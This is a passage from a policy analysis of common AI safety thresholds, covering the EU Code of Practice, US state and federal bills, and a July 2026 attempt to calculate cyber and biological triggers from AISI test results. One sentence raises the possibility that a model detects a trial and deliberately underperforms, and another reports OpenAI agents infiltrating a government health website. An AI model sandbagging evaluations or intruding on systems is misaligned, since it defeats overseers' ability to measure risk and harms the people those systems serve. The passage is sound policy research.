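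Common thresholds also appeal to companies because they could provide legal certainty. One agreed way to measure a threshold could save companies from preparing different evidence for each authority, but only if regulators accepted it.

A common floor might also be better for public trust than each company's promises, because a rule is easier to believe when a company can't change it by itself. The reaction to Anthropic's new policy damaged trust, since most news coverage described the policy as a retreat from the company's central safety promise. However, the company may be reluctant to accept a common floor because it couldn't change the rule by itself.

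Speed is probably the biggest obstacle. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep up. The Decoder noted reports from around the same time that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If a common floor relied on slow studies, such as Anthropic's laboratory trial, they could delay a release for months or finish after the company had replaced the model.

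Secrecy also makes agreement harder. OpenAI allows itself to redact safety results to protect intellectual property or public safety, and Anthropic also lists privacy and legal duties as reasons. Some redaction is justified, because a detailed description of a safeguard can help people defeat it, but a company can use the same reasons to hide a weak safeguard. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to obtain an outside review only if it removed important information from a report covering a model able to transform research. Otherwise, Williams and Freund wrote, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

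Investors probably push companies to move quickly as well. A company that has agreed to stop at a threshold can't assure them that its next model will arrive on time. However, a serious accident or a sudden ban could cost investors far more than a delay, so some may prefer predictable rules.

Fear of liability could also make companies cautious about signing. If a company declares that its model has crossed a shared threshold and the model later causes harm, the victims' lawyers could use that declaration against the company. A vague threshold that only the company interprets carries less of this risk. But a company that had met a recognised standard might find it easier to show that it had taken reasonable care. Competition law could also complicate an agreement, since rivals would be deciding together when to hold back their products.

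Companies' willingness to agree on a common minimum standard depends on how strict it is. Anthropic says it introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies now use similar filters. For those companies, a minimum near that level would require little new spending and would protect them from cheaper competitors. They are much less likely to agree on security that can withstand attacks by the most capable states, which Anthropic doubts any company can achieve alone. A company that expects to win the race would also give up the most by agreeing to stop.

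Agreement is therefore easiest on terms that would require the least change. But even a modest minimum standard would limit how far OpenAI, or any company with a similar clause, could lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival.

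## What laws and the European code of practice require, 2025 to 2026

Legal duties are harder to drop than voluntary promises, which a company can abandon by publishing a new policy, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Both laws leave the choice of thresholds mostly to the companies.

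### Who wrote the European code

The AI Act says little about how a developer should assess and reduce these risks. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model above the Act's compute threshold. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. This may take more time and effort, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

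The Commission's AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. Several of them already knew the debate about thresholds well. Yoshua Bengio had signed the Beijing red lines, and Markus Anderljung and two other researchers had advised using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Marta Ziosi later co-wrote the review of open problems in managing frontier risks.

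Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. All participants could comment on the drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

Developers could also talk to the drafters in separate workshops because, the European Commission explained, they were the code's "main addressees". The workshops followed Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Commission promised to give all participants high-level minutes.

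Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported in April 2025 that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting of the code (Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). According to CADE's summary of the report, *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, civil society groups could often do little more than react with emojis on an online platform. The campaigners also announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting, alleging conflicts of interest (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). At the end of June, less than two weeks before the code was published, a Tech Policy Press article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that a few American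 companies had received privileged access at a late stage.

Some of the code's opponents thought civil society had too much control. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warned of "possibly dangerous rules". The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

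The Commission's own account confirms that developers had meetings that other groups didn't. It's much harder to tell whether those meetings changed the text, because the public can't see who asked for what. Developers knew things the drafters needed to know, such as how long a test takes, so some separate meetings were probably justified, but the Commission could have offered civil society groups the same number of meetings.

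### How the thresholds changed between drafts

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, already sorted risks into "tiers of severity", but the drafters hadn't decided what each tier should require. They asked for comments on which cybersecurity standards should apply at each tier (Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action*). The draft also included outside testing and would have required companies to notify the EU two weeks before they began training a large model (The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*).

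Under a draft from the following months, each company would define how it would decide whether its safeguards had made a risk acceptable. The legal service Lexis+ reports that companies had to separate acceptable risk tiers from unacceptable ones. Under the third draft, from March 2025, companies would promise to keep risks "within acceptable levels". The drafters also removed the key performance indicators, which were meant to show whether a company was meeting its commitments, and strengthened the reporting requirements instead.

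In the final code, companies must define tiers for each systemic risk and explain how they use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They no longer seem to have to label any particular tier unacceptable. The tiers must meet three conditions:

- They must describe what a model can do, though they may also include risk estimates and other measures.
- They must be measurable.
- At least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached yet.

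This is close to the compromise that Anderljung and his co-authors had recommended.

The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests miss an ability, the model improves later or users defeat the safeguards. In the invented example at the start, a company whose limit was a 1.2% success rate for attackers might have to act at 1.0%. The code doesn't set a size for the margin.

If the risk isn't acceptable, the company can't go ahead. It must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. But the company decides what is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the duty to set the criteria in advance as the main protection. This protection is only partial, because a company can update its framework between releases as long as it records how and why, and it can estimate the risk in words such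 as "moderate", which leave plenty of room for interpretation.

### What the code made common

The code requires all signatories to assess the same four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three roughly match the areas that the Frontier Model Forum's members already shared.

For these four risks, a company can't replace the tiers with another kind of criterion. Anthropic signed the code but has no cyber threshold in its voluntary policy, so to comply it needs at least one measurable cyber tier in the framework it submits to the AI Office. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its completion, but the public may see less. The AI Office may therefore be able to compare the companies' cyber thresholds even where outsiders can't.

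The code also partly standardises measurement. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the relevant attackers would. They should also have enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks, which could constrain companies that release new models every few weeks. However, the code doesn't name a test or a passing score, so companies can still choose different ones.

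METR (2025) has turned the chapter into a template for a safety framework, with example wording and blanks for the company to fill in. If companies used it, outsiders could at least find the same information in the same place in each company's framework.

The code has two exemptions for models that add little new risk. A company needn't meet the code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A company can also skip outside testing for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". The earlier model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full assessment, which should limit gradual increases in risk. The security exemption has no such protection, so it will cover more capable models as open-weight models improve.

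### What each side complained about

A briefing by EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, observed that developers, other businesses and civil society wanted different things from the code. The biggest dispute was over which risks to include. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), pointed out that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, but that the third draft's main list left out discrimination and privacy. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) similarly argued that the Act requires developers to address all systemic risks, even if other businesses must address them too.

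The final code asks companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for additional risks, but does not include these rights in its list of four risks, apart from a mention under manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this a compromise. The compromise seems to favour those who wanted to concentrate on catastrophes, since a company must define a limit for a privacy risk only if it first finds that risk to be systemic.

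The human rights group WITNESS had also objected that the third draft no longer required outside evaluation by default (WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*). The final code does require it, except for the "similarly safe" models described above and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. Such a company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

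After release, companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These are probably the most useful provisions civil society obtained, because outsiders can check a company's claims even if they had no say in its thresholds.

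Companies complained mostly about cost and legal overreach. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another paper from the German lobby register, called parts of the draft "overly complex, inflexible" and said they went beyond the Act. Meta had already called the second draft "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

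But companies and campaigners sometimes agreed. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, welcomed the effort to make release decisions more transparent through acceptance criteria. It objected to two of the chosen risk categories and, like WITNESS, to weaker transparency requirements.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead work on the Act, told IAPP that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He said developers had also "obtained important concessions", so they had no excuse not to uphold the code (*European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*).

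### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to sign the code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a page by a participant in the drafting. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Cohere and IBM. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

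So five of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum in 2025 accepted a text that civil society had helped shape. The code let them keep their own thresholds, which must have made it easier to sign. It also gave them some of the legal certainty that companies want from common rules, although following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2025 and, from August 2027, will also apply to models that were already on the market (Gil Gasiola, *Delayed, Yet Full of Promise*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that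 the Commission takes a company's commitments under the code into account. Five weeks after the enforcement powers began, the Commission's page on the code mentioned no enforcement action, though the page isn't a record of cases.

These powers could eventually produce a common minimum standard without a new law. Each company has to justify its tiers, and the AI Office can compare the justifications. If it kept rejecting cyber tiers above a certain level, companies would learn the minimum. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. But a minimum that emerged from private correspondence would be hard for civil society to influence or even see, and a company could challenge it in court because the code doesn't specify one.

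### California, New York and Illinois

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" policy, with more public information from companies, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. It took no position on particular bills. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, was also a vice-chair of the European code.

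California's SB 53 followed in September 2025. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures. Anterola and colleagues used them as a benchmark in their July 2026 calculation.

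The definition covers only single incidents. If criminals used a model in ten separate attacks that killed 40 people each, 400 people would die, but none of the attacks would be large enough to count.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that raises attackers' success rate above 1.2%, and another sets its limit at 1.5%. If both then release models that they measure at 1.3%, only the first has broken the law, although the models are equally dangerous. The law makes promises more reliable, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, or to describe its threshold so vaguely that nobody could prove a violation.

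One reason to write the law this way was that the science was immature, as Bommasani and colleagues also stressed. A state that requires publication first can collect the evidence it would need to set a minimum later, although SB 53 doesn't require companies to measure the same things.

Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits. Without an audit, officials rely largely on what a company reports and what whistleblowers tell them. An auditor with access to internal records could find that a company skipped a test or released a model despite a bad result. In the example above, an auditor could also check whether the 1.3% result was correct for both models. But if an audit compares a company only with its own framework, the second company would still pass. The audit would reveal the difference between the two limits but wouldn't require either company to change.

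### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want a single federal system. In June 2026, they released a draft of a wider law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which the Republican Chip Roy called a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

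On 23 July, the two introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
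| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, over three years | Publish and follow a framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

As in California, the framework would have to explain which thresholds the company uses. But a new official in the Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks, and these would have to cover thresholds. The official could perhaps use them to set a common minimum, but the bill doesn't require it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the power to make rules as "narrow".

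The verifiers would go further than an auditor in Illinois, because they would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough as well as whether it keeps its promises. Under the bill, they would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike a limit on risk, this test could pass a more dangerous model and fail a safer one. For example, a model that brings $20 billion of benefits a year and $5 billion of expected catastrophic harm would pass, but one that brings $3 billion of benefits and $4 billion of harm would fail. A company could also pass by making an optimistic forecast of the benefits, unless the verifier challenged it.

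Each verifier would propose its own tests when it applied for a licence, so two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model. Companies might then look for the most lenient verifier. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, setting minimum requirements for their assessments, and taking away their licences if the models they approve turn out to be inadequately protected.

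The bill comes closest to a shared trigger in its emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier model that posed a present or impending catastrophic risk, judged by the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, regardless of the company's framework. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

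The definition of catastrophic risk also limits one form of risk creep. It excludes information only if people can find it somewhere other than in an AI model. A company therefore couldn't use this exclusion to dismiss the danger of its model's answers just because a rival's model already gave the same ones.

The compute threshold is less well designed, because the new official could raise it but not lower it. Only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less compute.

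OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September 2026, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it the most promising proposal so far because it relies on licensed verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, criticised how little detail the bill gives about the office that would have to run the system. Miranda Bogen of CDT told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wanted measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems they find as well.

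The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters argued for uniform standards instead of a different set in each state, and credited researchers and civil society with improving the draft. How much civil society groups would gain from the bill depends heavily on how strong the Commerce Department makes the minimum requirements. These would apply to every large developer in the country, and states would have little power to add stricter ones if they were weak.

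In September 2026, the bill was still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would require safety and security protections from any frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. The same day, it published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI agents had infiltrated a government health website.

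Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and respond as standards change. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", with technical advice from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

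The government hasn't yet published a draft law or a start date. It also hasn't said which companies the law would cover, what would count as a serious risk, or whether companies would choose their own thresholds. It promised to consult on the details, so civil society groups could still ask for a common minimum before the government settles the text.

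## An attempt to calculate common thresholds, July 2026

The European code and the American laws leave each company to choose its own limits. In a paper published on 20 July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate common limits for the three dangers that the leading companies track: cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. The project came from civil society. Its supervisor, Markov Grey, works at the French Center for AI Safety, which helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

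The paper proposes a trigger for cyberattacks and another for AI research, but none for biological weapons. Its authors present it as a method that others can improve and warn against treating the numbers as final.

### How the harm formula works

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues split attacks into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and calculate each pathway's expected harm as in the invented example at the start (attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success). They subtract the harm each pathway would cause without AI and add up the remainders. Then they multiply the total by a number for the release condition, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public interface.

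The procedure comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the 2025 paper by Murray and others, which has six steps:

1. Define the scenarios: who attacks, whom they attack, and how.
2. Build a risk model that breaks each scenario into parts.
3. Estimate the harm without AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as test scores.
5. Estimate how much a model with a given score would change the numbers.
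6. Combine everything into an overall estimate.

Murray and his co-authors would estimate the numbers by questioning panels of experts, also using language models as simulated experts. They would then run many random simulations to show how uncertain the final answer is. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues mostly chose single values themselves, without expert panels, and left the simulations for later.

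Their figures for ransomware attacks on large companies show how the calculation works. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion of added harm a year.

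This counts only the extra attempts. It assumes that the criminals behind the original 50,000 get no help from the model, which seems unlikely. If all 55,000 attempts succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm would be

(55,000 × 0.60 − 50,000 × 0.50) × $4 million = $32 billion.

The general formula in the paper allows for this, but the main results leave it out.

### Sixty-eight billion dollars, mostly from guesses

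Anterola and colleagues base the harm without AI on an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, choosing numbers that add up to that total. A model at the level of Mythos Preview would then add $67.9 billion a year if the public could use it freely.

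| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted users varies with the type of attacker. Identity checks will stop most petty criminals, but hackers working for a government can pose as a legitimate business.

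Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in the California and New York laws. To stay below it, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what public access would create. Conversely, if cutting exposure to 1.5% leaves $1 billion of harm, public access must add about $67 billion.

The 1.5% is less precise than it looks. It comes almost entirely from the authors' priors, or starting guesses, about how many extra attacks AI would cause, how often most of them would succeed, and how well each release condition would keep attackers out. They say so, and warn against using the numbers to decide on a release without independent checks.

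The result for vetted users depends heavily on those guesses. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting cuts the harm from gangs that extort large companies to 0.9% of the public level. If the true figure were 9%, these gangs alone would add $1.6 billion of harm a year, and vetted access would fail the test. The paper treats the multipliers as targets for auditors, who could measure how often false identities get through or how often users defeat the filters.

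The result for public access is much more robust. The estimated harm would still be $13.6 billion if cybercrime without AI cost only $100 billion a year. The calculation also ignores the help that AI gives defenders, but including it wouldn't change the conclusion. About 73% of the harm comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, and $18.25 billion would remain even if defenders stopped all the extra crimes of this kind.

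However, the result is robust partly because the limit is so low. One billion dollars is 0.2% of $500 billion, so any popular tool that made cybercrime slightly worse would exceed it. The laws also apply the $1 billion limit to a single incident, while most of the harm in this calculation comes from small frauds. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference.

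A low limit also can't separate dangerous models from weaker ones. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that never completed their main test, a simulated network attack, would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm. On those figures, public access would have been unacceptable well before Mythos Preview. The harm calculation therefore doesn't show where on the test to set the trigger, and they say that their trigger doesn't depend on it. Their proposal is in effect a capability threshold of the kind most companies already use, with a shared test.

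### The simulated attack and its trigger

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The AI agent starts with no passwords. It has to find flaws, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database, according to The Decoder.

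The network has no human defenders, and the agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that nobody could say whether it would succeed against strong defences.

Anterola and colleagues chose this test because it was hard enough to distinguish the best models in July and, unlike the Cybench puzzles they rejected, it covers a whole attack. The table combines their figures with later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

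| Model | Released | Average steps reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a smaller budget) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in a later report |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version |
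| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Under the proposed rule, a developer must strengthen its safeguards when its model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero. Every model gets the same software and a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The testers fix the number of runs in advance.

Under the common floor, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to act in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the test, but the company had no cyber threshold.

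### One success is enough

Anterola and colleagues didn't want the result to depend on "a single noisy draw", so they would calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, the range of true completion rates that fit the results reasonably well, and act only if its lower end is above zero.

This doesn't work. Suppose a model completes the attack once in ten runs. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the rate *L* at which the chance of seeing at least one success would be only 2.5%:

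1 − (1 − *L*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *L* ≈ 0.0025.

A rate of 0.25% is tiny but above zero, so the trigger fires. It would also fire after one success in a hundred runs, or in a thousand. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring a single success, and the interval adds nothing.

On 23 July, three days after the paper came out, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had completed the attack once in ten runs. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Under the proposed rule, Kimi K3 would trigger the same floor as a model that succeeds six times in ten.

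That may be the right outcome. If the success was genuine, Kimi K3 can do it, and Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights within days, which it couldn't undo. But if one success is enough, the rule should be written that way, because a bound that seems to guard against luck may give companies and regulators false confidence.

The chance of triggering the rule then depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true completion rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of triggering it in ten runs, and a 63% chance in a hundred. A model with a true rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs and not triggering the rule. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger would ask for as few runs as possible, so all companies would need to use the same number.

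For the same reason, the older models' zeros are weaker evidence of a low completion rate than they seem. The paper puts the completion rates of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex below 5%, but ten failures in a row are compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. AISI also gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex only five full-budget runs each.

One solution would be to require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%. With ten runs, a model would need three successes to cross the trigger. GPT-5.5's first reported result would have fallen below the trigger and its later one above it, so ten runs are probably too few. With a hundred runs, a model would need 11 successes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a price of about $85 for a full run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500, a trivial amount for a frontier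 developer.

Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because any other number would need defending. They have a point, since companies could argue for years about 5% or 10%, while everyone can see whether a model has succeeded at all. But the token budget is an arbitrary number too. Models keep doing better as they use more tokens, so a model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion, which would cost a criminal gang about $850 at the same prices.

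### Harder networks

The completion test is the lowest of three proposed levels. The middle level is finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, and the highest is breaking into well-defended networks. A company would presumably need stronger safeguards at each level. Anterola and colleagues thought AI systems had already reached the middle level for open-source software, in which one set of AI agents had found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

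By December 2026, AISI had evidence about the highest level. It had built a better-defended network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

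AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

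Another evaluator, Irregular, had reached a different conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. The two evaluators used different networks, so both may be right. A common threshold would have to define "hardened", or the same model could cross it at one laboratory and not at another.

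Tests also become obsolete quickly. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If a shared threshold is tied to a particular test network, the companies will need a quick way to agree on a replacement.

### A network of probabilities instead of a chain

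*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* mostly multiplies separate numbers, which can give a wrong result when the numbers share a cause. In an invented example, an attack has two stages and half of the attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers pass each stage 90% of the time and unskilled ones 10%, so the average for each stage is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a success rate of 25%. But the skilled half succeed 81% of the time and the unskilled half 1%, so the true rate is 41%.

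*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, the Berkeley paper from January 2026, proposes using a Bayesian network, which can handle this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts connected by arrows, in which the probability of each fact depends on the facts whose arrows point to it. In the invented case, arrows would run from the attacker's skill to both stages. If investigators learned that an attacker had passed the first stage, the network would raise the probability that the attacker was skilled from 50% to 90%, and the probability of passing the second stage from 50% to 82%.

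Analysts can use the network to combine test scores, expert opinion and reports of real attacks, and can update it as evidence arrives. The Berkeley paper describes two cases investigated by Anthropic that could supply such evidence. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, a Chinese state-sponsored group was leaving 80–90% of its tactical work to AI.

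The paper applies the method to phishing, which the simulated network attack doesn't measure. This would fill a large gap, because phishing for passwords is the biggest item in Anterola and colleagues' total, at $19.2 billion. Anterola and colleagues also recommend replacing their separate pathways with a causal graph or attack tree, so the two teams broadly agree on how to improve the model.

But a Bayesian network needs numbers, and every arrow requires more of them. Two companies could build similar networks, enter different numbers and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Berkeley paper doesn't propose a definitive threshold either. A single test is easier to defend as a rule that outsiders can check. A network would be more useful for deciding beforehand how difficult the test should be.

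### Why there is no biological trigger

The three companies' thresholds for helping people with modest training to make known biological weapons have similar wording, but Anterola and colleagues found no good way to measure whether a model has reached them. Anthropic has written that it's hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold.

They divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading detection. An attacker has to get through each necessary stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. If, in a simplified invented case, the chances at four stages were 50%, 10%, 10% and 20%, the attacker would succeed 0.1% of the time. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double this to only 0.2%.

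The physical stages therefore give some protection, though perhaps less than this suggests. There may be several ways to acquire materials or deliver an agent. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Better design software and laboratory robots could also make the physical stages easier.

Existing tests mostly cover the stages where knowledge is the obstacle. Leading models score about 52% on a virology test where human experts average about 22%, and they have reached the ceiling on written questions about planning. Anthropic's trials, which compare people's work with and without a model, come closest to testing the whole process. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning level. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly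 less helpful than Opus 4.5.

These trials were small, and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance. A model might also detect that it is in a trial and deliberately perform worse. Other companies can't repeat the trials because Anthropic hasn't standardised them.

There have also been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage but can't check their estimates against outcomes. Cybersecurity researchers, by contrast, can compare theirs with thousands of real attacks.

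Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future trigger might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulations. The trigger might fire if the model at least doubled the chance of a successful attack in at least 10% of the simulations. Most of the help would also have to come at the stages that now hold attackers back, which are acquiring materials, preparing the agent and delivering it.

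They were right not to invent a number, but their standard may be too demanding for a first common minimum. OpenAI and Anthropic have already added safeguards to some models because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a biological threshold. Developers could all adopt that precaution now by agreeing which results are good enough to rule out the danger. A model without those results would need safeguards, even though nobody could say how much harm it would cause.

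### A speed test for AI research

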